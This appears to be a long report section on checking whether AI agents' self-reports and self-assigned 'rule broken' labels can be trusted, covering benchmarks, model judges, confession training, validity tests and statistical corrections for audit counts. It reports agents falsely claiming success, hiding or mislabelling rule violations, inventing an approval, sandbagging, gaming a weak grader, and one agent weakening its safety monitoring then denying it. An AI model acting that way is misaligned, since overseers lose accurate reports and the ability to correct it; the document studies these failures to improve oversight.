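A false report can be convincing. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong branch really had merged them, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. A reviewer who checked the tests would have found them genuine. Only the destination was wrong, and the developer discovered this because the original request still showed conflicts.

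Reports also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared 5,115 reports from the same collection with logs of the agents' actions. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable in a summary, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But if an agent broke a rule in one action and chose what to mention without regard to the rule, its report would mention the violation only about one time in eleven.

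Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents stated earlier. In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, they sorted every step into a few broad kinds, such as reading, writing and running commands. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the work (rank correlation 0.55). For instance, an agent that planned to run the tests but never did might still report that they passed.

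Part of this correlation may come from how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured it. Both measures use the same log, and a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, even if the agent didn't draw on its plan when writing the report. They adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but length doesn't measure how varied the actions were. The cases they checked by hand are more persuasive. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only searched the test files, not run them.

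### Reports after a broken rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the company's conduct label. It tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. One task was to release a payment that needed two signatures and had only one. The rule was either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. To keep the rule, an agent had to leave the task unfinished and report back. A program detected violations from the tools' logs and the final state of the system.

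Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the final reports from 178 violations into five types. The totals below combine all 12 models.

| Treatment of the violation in the final report | Reports (of 178) |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 (34%) |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 (28%) |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 (24%) |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 (13%) |
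| Left the violation out | 2 (1%) |

Only 67 reports (38%) disclosed the violation. The 49 that described the action without calling it a violation are still useful, because a reader who knows the rule can recognize what happened. For example, an agent might write "I released the payment through the emergency option" but wrongly label its conduct "no rule broken". If the company keeps only the label, it loses the description that would help a reviewer catch the error.

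The models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to disclose their violations. Six of the 12 models had much higher violation rates than the rest, and they disclosed 24 of their 119 violations in the sample (20%). The other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). If this pattern holds elsewhere, a low count of self-reported violations could come from an agent that rarely breaks rules or from one that often breaks them but seldom discloses it.

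Lee and colleagues ran each task with and without added pressure to finish, which included an instruction to see the task through and reminders whenever the agent stopped. These percentages cover only cases in which a model broke the rule under pressure and kept it otherwise, with at most ten cases per model for each placement of the rule. To check the sorting, the same judge model labeled 21 runs twice, with a κ of 0.81 for the type of report, which measures only how consistent the judge was.

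### Using another model to check the report

A developer who can't rely on an agent's report might ask a second model to read the whole run and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested how well five judges, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could separate false successes from real ones in the customer-service conversations. The highest AUROC for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message, up from 0.58 with the full conversation. Giving that judge the full task specification raised its score about as much, to 0.63.

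A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies did much better. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it depended on the vocabulary of its domain. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks in familiar domains, but fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

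Advani also reports that the judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but a low score on this test isn't evidence of poor judgment. The agent had failed in every run tested, but had reported "success" in half of them and "fail" in the rest. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score exactly 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest score, 0.27, is more informative because it means the judge usually rated the falsely reported runs as more complete than the honestly reported ones.

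Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar leniency when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to match claims in reports with actions in the log. They hand-coded the evidence for 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, without seeing the model's verdicts. They labeled 36 of the claims as supported, and the model labeled 66 as supported. The model's labels were "supported" for 37 claims that they had labeled unsupported, and the reverse was true for 7. Agreement between the two sets of labels was κ = 0.19. They reported that the check had failed and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts about unsupported claims.

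Judges can do better if they have precise instructions and the right records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims, checks each one against the records for the four kinds of problem they had found earlier, and has to quote its evidence. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, those figures were 60% and 79%.

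In this comparison, a strong model alone was not enough, at least with such a brief request. Even the better method missed about 60 of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims. It also flagged some claims because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing software packages had created a particular file. The detector flagged the report because nobody had checked for the file afterward, although that command normally creates it.

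For its own checks, the company should give the second model the report, the list of changed files and the test output, and ask it about one claim at a time. A broad question such as "Did the agent succeed?" makes it easy for the second model to accept a confident summary.

### Mistakes, ignorance and deliberate misreporting

Suppose the agent reports that all tests passed when they did not. It may have misread the test output, which is a mistake. It may have assumed the tests would pass and never run them, which is ignorance. Or it may have seen a test fail and reported a pass anyway, which is deliberate misreporting. The label is false in all three cases, but the company would respond to each differently. Clearer test output might prevent the mistake, and a compulsory test run would remove the ignorance, but neither would do much about deliberate misreporting.

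Most of these studies can't tell the three apart, because that requires evidence of what the agent knew when it wrote the report.

| Study | What it compares | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Advani; Arnal and colleagues | The reported outcome and the final result | That a report is false, but not why |
| Kumar and colleagues | The reported outcome, the result and the agent's written reasoning | Some cases in which the agent noticed trouble and claimed success anyway |
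| Yang and colleagues; Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims in the report and earlier records | Whether contrary or supporting evidence was available, but not whether the agent took it in |
| Lee and colleagues | The rule, the agent's reasoning, its actions and its report | Whether the agent knew the rule, and sometimes whether it knew that it was breaking it |

The desktop agent sometimes wrote down its doubts. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it was done, which is hard to explain as ignorance. Remarks about trouble are usually weaker evidence that an agent knew it had failed, because agents often run into difficulties and recover. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in 83% of the failed runs, but also in 45% of the successful ones. Failed runs were also longer, which gave such phrases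 more chances to appear. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

Unfinished-Bench comes closer to showing deliberate misreporting. In 87 of the 98 sampled violations of rules from internal documents, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting, so few of the agents can have been unaware of the rule they broke. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to make a payment that lacked a signature. It noted that a special payment method was for resending payments that a bank had returned, which didn't apply, and used the method anyway. In its final report, it described this as following the documentation. In another run, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that the finance chief had never given, submitted a regulatory form, and presented the approval as fact.

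An agent that knows a rule may still not know that its action broke it. In 37 of the 178 violations, the agent broke the rule by mistake or during what it meant as a test. In 30%, it argued that an exception applied, and in 20% it assumed that the tools would block anything forbidden. An agent that believed any of these things could sincerely report compliance. The published counts don't show how many of the 60 false reports of compliance came from such runs, so 60 is an upper limit on how many were deliberate.

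Denials that look deliberate also occur outside benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. The company suggested that the behavior could be a benign kind of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Without evidence of the agent's internal representations, an outsider can tell from the log that the denial was false, but not what caused it.

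The software company could examine the 12 violations that its agent missed in the audit. For each one, the company can check whether the agent had opened the file with the rule and whether it mentioned the rule before acting. The company can also show the same record to the same model in a fresh context. If the model still writes "no rule broken", it probably misunderstands the rule. If it now writes "rule broken", the model can recognize the violation, so inability doesn't explain the original label. Self-attribution bias could explain the difference without any intent to mislead.

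The company could also rerun some tasks and change only the stated consequences of admitting a violation. It would tell the agent in half of the tasks that an admission leads to extra work, and in the other half that it leads to nothing. If the agent admits fewer violations when admission leads to extra work, and the violations are equally clear in both halves, then something other than ignorance is affecting its labels. The agent might also work more carefully in one half, so a program or a person would have to establish the true violations in both.

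### Training models to report honestly

Ordinary training can discourage a model from admitting failure. If a grader rewards answers that look successful, an admission such as "I could not make this work" may lower the score. OpenAI tries to remove this penalty with confessions, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first gives its normal answer, and a further message then asks for a report on it. The report must list what the answer should have achieved, including implicit objectives as well as explicit instructions, and mark each item. It also notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

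During training, a separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, including how complete the list is and how accurate the analysis is. The score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing any reward it got by cheating.

The reward model can be wrong about whether the answer complied, so a convincing lie in the confession could also earn a reward. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more because it is easier to prove. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. Fooling the grader is the better strategy for the answer. In the confession, the model can point to the trick, which a judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts that honest account more than half the time and would accept a false one only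 half the time, honesty earns the higher reward on average.

OpenAI tested this reasoning by training a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by adding the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the count was correct. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had not complied.

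OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. Averaged over those tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. To check a label such as "rule broken", the company needs the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share must be higher than 4.4%, and it depends on how often the model broke instructions. If the model broke them in half of the cases, it concealed or overlooked about 9% of its violations, and if it broke them in a tenth of the cases, 44%.

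Almost all of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can make a model more willing to report what it knows, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. If the company's agent thinks that "leave the test files alone" doesn't cover the helper files, its confession, though honest, will still list that rule as satisfied. A reward model with the same misunderstanding might score the confession highly.

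In follow-up work with a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues had a separate judge model sort confessions into five categories: saying that the bad behavior made the answer fail an objective, mentioning the behavior elsewhere, expressing uncertainty about it, leaving it out, or denying it. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because false confessions were already rare. When the model had misbehaved, training moved many confessions from "unsure" to a clear admission that it had failed an objective.

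Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. The test concerned *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. In this case, the motive was that a high score would keep its developers from deploying it. Barak and colleagues read the apparent misses and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give its motive. Such an admission would be enough for the company's "rule broken" label, because the codebook leaves motives out.

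Self-report fine-tuning, another training method, uses examples in which a model admits factual errors when asked about them. Its developers then tested whether the habit carried over when they instructed the model to pursue a hidden objective alongside an ordinary task. The trained models were more likely to reveal the objective when questioned. But the objective was written in their instructions, so they only had to disclose text they had in front of them. Admitting an error that a model never noticed, or a tendency that it picked up in training, could be much harder, and this result doesn't show that the method works for either.

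Confessions also depend on what the model lists. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about what developers ask but leave out problems that nobody foresaw. Asking for implicit objectives reduces this risk, because the model has to supply some of the standards itself. In the case of the customer's password in a public log, no written rule covered passwords, so a confession would help only if the agent listed "protect customer data" among the things it should have done.

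## Testing whether the labels measure what they are named for

Suppose the company improves its codebook until the agent and an independent coder reach an α of 0.90 on "rule broken". The 6% could still be a poor measure of how often the agent breaks rules. If both wrongly read "leave the test files alone" as not covering helper files, they will give every edit to a helper file the same wrong label.

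### Agreement on a wrong answer

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coders who agree are also coding well. Three people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages from teachers using an AI system. The people's sets of codes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.52 with one another but only 0.30 with the models' sets, which would usually be taken to mean that the models coded worse. An education researcher who had not done any of the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 pairs where the researcher preferred one set and the choice was between a person's and a model's, the researcher chose the person's set 51.5% of the time.

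On some codes, the people agreed fairly well with one another, but the researcher agreed more often with the models. For a code about language and literacy skills, the people's overlap was 0.48. The researcher endorsed this code 61% of the time when only a model had applied it, compared with 30% when only a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people shared too narrow a reading. That would explain the 61%, but the researcher also rejected most of the cases that only a person had marked, so the people seem to have read the code differently, not just more narrowly.

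Another expert might have sided with the people. The evidence on each code is also limited, with a median of 18 disputed pairs. And because the researcher chose between whole sets, the other codes in a set could affect the result for any one code. But the study shows that measuring agreement and asking an expert can lead to different conclusions.

Models can also agree with one another without matching people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three models and three law students score legal analyses written by GPT-5.4. On thoroughness, the models' α was 0.41, but their scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues call the models reliable but not valid. However, the students' own α was only 0.09 because nearly all their scores were high, and this makes their average noisy. By the standard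 formula for averaged ratings, even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) avoids this problem, though with small, older models. Nine people scored 300 answers, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. Llama 3 8B gave 97% of the answers the same score on all three tries, but its scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28.

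### Kinds of evidence for validity

Some properties, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime, can't be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such a property a *construct* and points out that researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. COMPAS, a risk assessment system used in US courts, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. But police arrest some innocent people and never arrest some guilty ones, so even accurate arrest records could misstate how much crime people commit.

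"Rule broken" has a similar gap between what is observed and what the reader wants to know. Anyone can see that a file was edited, but a manager who reads the 6% probably wants to know how far to trust the agent to follow instructions. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to examine model judges. An overseer checking self-labels can start with four questions.

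| Question | Usual name | For "rule broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the categories cover the behavior of concern? | Content validity | Copying a password into a public log breaks no written rule, so the label leaves it out |
| Do the labels match an outside criterion? | Criterion validity | They should match a program's list of forbidden file changes |
| Do they track other measures of the same thing, and not something else? | Convergent and discriminant validity | They should be more common where reviewers complain of ignored instructions, but not simply wherever the task failed |
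| Do they change when the behavior changes, and only then? | Sensitivity to the construct, and invariance | A forbidden edit should change the label, but a more cheerful summary should not |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so passing one test doesn't establish it. They also warn that comparing a measure with others nobody has validated can create false confidence. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other systems that rely on arrests, but the comparison wouldn't reveal the fault they share. The company could make this mistake by checking self-labels only against a program that compares files before and after a task, since the labels and the program may both miss an edit that the agent made and then reversed.

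The consequences of using a measure matter too. If the company retrains its agent whenever the count of violations rises, the agent may learn to report fewer violations instead of committing fewer.

### Controlled edits

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that research on model judges has mostly tested whether verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes. A judge that gives every item the same verdict would pass that test, so they also measured how often verdicts change when the correct answer does.

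The judges had to decide whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. A model made small edits to the sentences. Some edits widened the claim, for instance by changing "some" to "all", and some made it firmer, for instance by deleting "may". Others changed only the format, style or word order. After a second model checked the edits, three people compared each edited sentence with its original, without knowing which was which. An edit stayed in the study only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect.

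Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences. The researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of the meaningful edits. Judges changed their verdicts most often when an edit widened the claim (38.3%), less often when it made the claim firmer (26.2%), and least often when it removed a hedge (21.0%).

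Some judges may have noticed a change without adjusting their ratings enough to cross the cut-off. The percentages were also measured on scientific claims and may be quite different for labels of conduct. But the company can use the same method, including having people check the edits. The checkers rejected 42 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim. Some edits meant to be harmless also failed, because the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In the first batch of padded sentences, a majority of the checkers saw a change of meaning in 67% of the sentences.

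### Tests for "rule broken"

| Test | Result that counts against the labels |
|---|---|
| Insert cases whose correct label is known | The agent misses a kind of violation that the codebook includes, or marks clean cases |
| Change one fact in the record | The label stays the same although the correct answer has changed |
| Reword the agent's report without changing its conduct | The label changes more often than when the agent labels an unchanged record twice |
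| Rename or reorder the categories, with the same definitions | The label changes more often than on a repeat run |
| Compare the labels with the state of the files | The files show a forbidden change in tasks labeled "no rule broken" |

For the first test, the company can insert forbidden edits into clean records and have a person confirm each one. It should include the codebook's near-hits and near-misses as well as obvious violations. Suppose the agent marks 38 of 40 cases where the forbidden edit remains, but only 4 of 20 where the record shows the agent restoring the file. Its label then means roughly "a forbidden change is still there", which is narrower than the codebook's definition.

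The inserted cases should not differ from the clean ones in some obvious way. If every record with a violation is longer than the clean records, an agent could do well on the company's test without recognizing any violations. Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that used only surface features of paired answers, such as length and punctuation. On four public test sets, these programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

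For the second test, the easiest fact to change is the user's rule. Suppose the company has 60 records in which the agent edited a test file after the user had told it not to. The company copies each record, changes the copy so that the user allows such edits, and removes any later mention of the original rule. It leaves the agent's commands unchanged. It then asks the agent to label each version in a separate conversation, where the work appears in the agent's own earlier turns, as in normal use.

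| | Edit allowed: "rule broken" | Edit allowed: "no rule broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit forbidden: "rule broken" | 9 | 21 |
| Edit forbidden: "no rule broken" | 3 | 27 |

The agent labels 30 of the 60 forbidden edits "rule broken", so its sensitivity is 50%. In 9 of those cases, it also writes "rule broken" when the user allowed the edit, so it seems to be reacting to an edited test regardless of the rule. It labels both versions correctly in only 21 pairs, or 35%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 48%. The company shouldn't count every changed label as correct, because 3 of the 24 changes are in the wrong direction.

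In another 27 pairs, the agent writes "no rule broken" both times. It may have overlooked the edit or misunderstood the rule. The company can ask it to list the changed test files before it labels the record. If it lists the right file and still writes "no rule broken", it didn't overlook the edit.

For the rewording test, the company could change "I edited the login test so that it passes" to "The login test needed an edit and now passes". Both sentences disclose the edit. Suppose the agent changes its label for 3 of the 60 records when it relabels them without rewording, and for 15 after the rewording. The 12 extra changes are evidence against the labels' validity. If most of the 12 are from "rule broken" to "no rule broken", the label partly depends on how the summary presents the edit.

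The company could also rename "rule broken" to "instruction violated", keep the definition, and reverse the order in which the labels are listed. If the agent then assigns many labels differently, it is relying on a category's name or position and not only on its definition.

A good match between the labels and the state of the files supports the labels only for rules that a program can check. The agent may also behave differently with edited records if it notices something odd about them. The company should therefore run some live tasks in which a rule gets in the way of finishing, and check the self-labels from those too.

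### Validation without an answer key

For some labels, such as the tone of a message, nobody has a trusted set of correct answers. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that doesn't need one.

1. A model labels a passage.
2. The model writes new passages from that label and a broad description of the original's topic, length and style.
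3. A program measures how similar in meaning the original is to the new passages.
4. If the original is much less similar to them than they usually are to one another, the test rejects the label.

The method also has two preliminary checks. The model should assign the original label to at least 90% of the passages it wrote, and passages written for different labels should differ.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. In one experiment, Hansen chose one topic that each text discussed and one that it did not, so the correct answers were known. The model got nine of the ten answers right. The test rejected the wrong answer, but also two of the right ones. When the model labeled the same texts "clear" or "vague", the test rejected three of the five labels, even though the instructions defined both terms.

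The first preliminary check may be the most useful part for the company. The model labeled two texts "mostly negative" on a five-point sentiment scale, then wrote new passages to fit that label. It labeled only 5% to 7% of the new passages "mostly negative". The company could have its agent write 100 short records that fit "partly completed", then label them in a fresh context. If the agent labels few of them "partly completed", it isn't using that category consistently.

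The second preliminary check has a flaw. As Hansen describes it, the cut-off comes from repeating the same comparison between the same two labels. About 95% of comparisons would therefore pass even if the labels made no difference to the passages.

Another weakness is that the same model writes and reads the passages, so the test would miss an error that the model makes in both steps. Hansen acknowledges this but considers such errors unlikely. However, a misunderstood definition would produce them. For example, an agent that thinks helper files are exempt could write a "no rule broken" record in which it edits a helper file, and then label that record "no rule broken". The full test is also better suited to labels that describe a whole passage, because one forbidden edit among 200 actions would barely affect how similar two records are.

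### Asking a model about its habits

The company could also ask the agent how careful it usually is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' answers to such questions match their behavior. Earlier studies had used personality tests designed for people, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

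The answers formed five traits, including caution and wordiness, and were very consistent within each trait (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was at least 0.93). Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary prompts. Three model judges rated all of them on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The people's ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.51 on average, but with the models' self-descriptions at only 0.09. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

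On a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. A company that used only model judges to check the models would have thought these self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several traits, so the result needs repeating.

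With only 20 prompts, the models may have had too few chances to show some traits. Their self-descriptions also depended on the question format, since statements to agree with and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders.

These results don't show that self-labels fail in the same way. A model answers a questionnaire about its general habits without a record to check, but when it labels its own actions, it can look back at them. Still, the company shouldn't use an agent's description of itself as careful to support the agent's "no rule broken" labels.

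Self-descriptions may not be reliable enough even to compare two agents. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. If two agents overstate their carefulness by different amounts, the less careful one could appear more careful.

### Categories with no agreed fact

Some of these tests need a known correct answer, which categories such as "deceptive" and "reluctant" may not have. Two people may disagree about whether a false report is deceptive because only one of them thinks deception requires intent, and more evidence about the agent would not settle that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach call a concept *essentially contested* when it has several, sometimes conflicting, meanings that depend on context. Their main example is fairness. They argue that many technical disputes about how to measure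 fairness are really disputes about values, and that anyone who measures a contested concept should say which meaning they are using.

One reply is to replace the contested word with a description of observable acts, as the codebook does for intent. "Deceptive" could become "the agent wrote in its final message that the tests passed, but the log shows a failure", and "reluctant" could become "the agent objected before starting". The company could then run all its tests of the label. For instance, it could change the test result in the log and see whether the label changes.

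This makes the labels easier to check but leaves out part of what the original word meant. An agent can mislead a user without saying anything false, for example by reporting that all tests passed without mentioning that it deleted the one that failed. An honest mistake about a test result would also count the same as a lie.

The substitute can also distort comparisons. Jacobs and Wallach describe health care systems that were meant to find the patients who most needed care but used the cost of their care instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less even when they were just as ill, and only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black. Counting false statements could distort a comparison of agents in a similar way. An agent that writes detailed reports makes many checkable claims, while one that writes only "Done" makes hardly any. The first could have a higher count of false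 statements even though it tells its users far more.

Careful readers can also recognize qualities that no single act defines. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one code covered teaching support adapted to students' levels, which coders often had to infer from context. In disputed cases, the researcher endorsed this code 86% of the time when a person had applied it and 27% of the time when a model had. People were also fairly consistent about how cautious the models in Contreras's study were (reliability was 0.62), although caution can take many forms.

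The company can therefore use its agent to label specific acts and several people to judge whether a sample of reports is misleading, recording where those people disagree. It should call the agent's count "false statements about test results" rather than "deception", because a manager who reads that 2% of reports were deceptive may assume that the other 98% were honest.

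## Sampling, correcting counts and repeating the check

A person can read only a few hundred of the company's 10,000 tasks, so the choice of tasks limits what an audit can find. Reviewing only the 600 tasks that the agent marked "rule broken" would reveal false alarms but no missed violations, because those are all in the other 9,400 tasks. In the 200-task audit, the independent coder agreed with 8 of the agent's 10 marks, so a review of all 600 should confirm about 480 and find about 120 false alarms. The coder also found violations in 12 of the 190 audited tasks that the agent had labeled clean. At that rate, the 9,400 tasks contain about 594 violations, more than the estimated 480 in the marked tasks.

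### Checking the tasks labeled clean

Suppose a better agent also marks 600 tasks, and reviewers check a random 300 of its 9,400 clean labels and find no violations. If 1% of those 9,400 tasks contained a violation, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the company can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 1%, which still allows for up to 94 missed violations. If 480 of the agent's 600 marks are right, it may have caught as few as 480 of 574 violations, or 84%.

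That calculation assumes that reviewers notice every violation in the tasks they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated that ruling out a violation rate above 5% takes about 59 clean records if the reviewer misses nothing, 75 if the reviewer catches 80% of violations, and 119 if the reviewer catches half. If the company's reviewers catch 80%, its upper limit rises from 94 tasks to about 117.

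### Rare violations

Random sampling works badly for a rare category. Suppose the agent deletes a file without asking in about 1% of tasks. A random sample of 200 tasks would contain two of these cases on average, and 13% of samples that size would contain none. Mohl and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 confirmed violations to get a useful estimate of sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, reviewers would have to read all 10,000 tasks to find that many.

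The company can find more of them by *stratified sampling*, dividing the tasks into groups and checking a larger share of the tasks in the suspicious groups. The agent has marked 80 tasks as unapproved deletions, and a program has found delete commands in the logs of another 420.

| Stratum | Tasks | Checked | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the agent | 80 | 80 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
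| Delete command, no mark | 420 | 140 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Neither | 9,500 | 380 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 61 | | 105 |

The weight is the number of tasks in the stratum divided by the number checked, so each violation found in the last stratum counts as 25. The reviewers found 61 violations, compared with about six expected in a random sample of 600 tasks. Without weights, the agent appears to have caught 50 of the 61 (82%), but weighting raises the estimated total to about 105, so the 50 it caught are 48% of violations.

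Weighting can change the result this much in practice too. Mohl and colleagues used models to search agents' records for flaws in benchmarks, and had people check more of the flagged records than of the unflagged ones. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 records that people confirmed as having ambiguous answer formats, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated sensitivity was 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%. The true sensitivity may be even lower, because the reviewers could see the models' output while they worked.

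The company's table is weakest in the last stratum, where only one violation was found in the 380 tasks checked. That result is compatible with anything from 1 to about 139 violations among the stratum's 9,500 tasks, so the agent's sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 62%. Checking more of these tasks would narrow the range, but slowly. It may take less work to look for another sign of a possible violation, such as scripts that remove files as a side effect, and move the tasks with that sign into their own stratum.

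### Correcting the 6%

The company already has a random audit of 200 tasks that it can use to estimate the overall rate of broken rules. The coder found violations in 20 of those tasks (10%), while the agent marked 10 (5%). The agent marked 6% of all 10,000 tasks. The company can combine these three figures in several ways.

The oldest method uses the agent's error rates and comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. *Specificity* is the share of clean tasks that the agent labels clean, here 178 of 180, or 98.9%. The tasks that the agent marks consist of the violations it catches and the clean tasks it marks by mistake:

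share marked = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.060 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.400 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.049 / 0.389 = 12.6%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model judges.

A second method adds the average difference between the coder's and the agent's labels to the agent's rate, without using the error rates. In the audit, the coder's rate was 5 points higher, so the estimate is 6% + 5% = 11%. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami and co-authors apply a related idea to regressions, which they call *design-based supervised learning*. The company could use it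 to test whether longer tasks lead to more violations, with the agent's labels for all tasks and the coder's labels for a sample.

A third method adjusts for the difference only to the extent that the agent's marks predict the coder's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, this is the most precise of the methods they compare in large samples. It amounts to estimating the violation rate separately for marked and unmarked tasks, then weighting each rate by the number of tasks in its group. In the audit, 80% of marked tasks and 6.3% of unmarked tasks contained a violation, so the estimate is 480 marked tasks plus 594 unmarked tasks, or 1,074 in total (10.7%).

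All the estimates follow one pattern:

estimate = 10% + *k* × (6% − 5%)

They start from the coder's 10% and differ in how they treat the extra point in the agent's overall rate.

| Method | *k* | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | ± 4.2 |
| Partial adjustment | 0.74 | 10.7% | ± 3.5 |
| Average difference | 1 | 11.0% | ± 3.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 2.57 | 12.6% | about ± 8 |

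The 1978 formula attributes the extra marks to extra violations. Since the agent catches only 40% of violations, one more mark per 100 tasks implies about 2.6 more violations. But the audited tasks were a random sample of the same 10,000, and chance could easily produce a gap of one percentage point. The other two corrections attribute the gap to chance.

The 1978 formula also has the widest margin, because it divides by a small number that the company knows poorly. The interval for sensitivity ran from about 22% to 61%, and the formula gives a true rate of 23% at the low end and 8% at the high end. In this example, the correction is less precise than ignoring the self-labels. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using model judges and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. Intervals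 from the 1978 formula were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the partial adjustment.

The formula fails when an agent marks almost nothing. If the agent had marked fewer than 1.1% of tasks, its false-alarm rate, the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but doing so here would turn an uninformative count into a report of perfect conduct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines transaction agents in production, describes a batch in which the model judge flagged nothing, leaving no signal to correct. It concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. The average-difference method works better in this case because, with no marks at all, it returns the human estimate.

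The 1978 formula assumes that the agent's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audited tasks as in the rest. If that holds, the company can use one month's audit to correct another month's count, even if violations have become more common. The other two corrections don't need constant error rates, but they do require the audited tasks to be a random sample of the tasks being counted.

Every correction also assumes the coder is right. If the coder overlooks one violation in five and raises no false alarms, the audit's 10% should be 12.5%, and no method in the table can detect the error.

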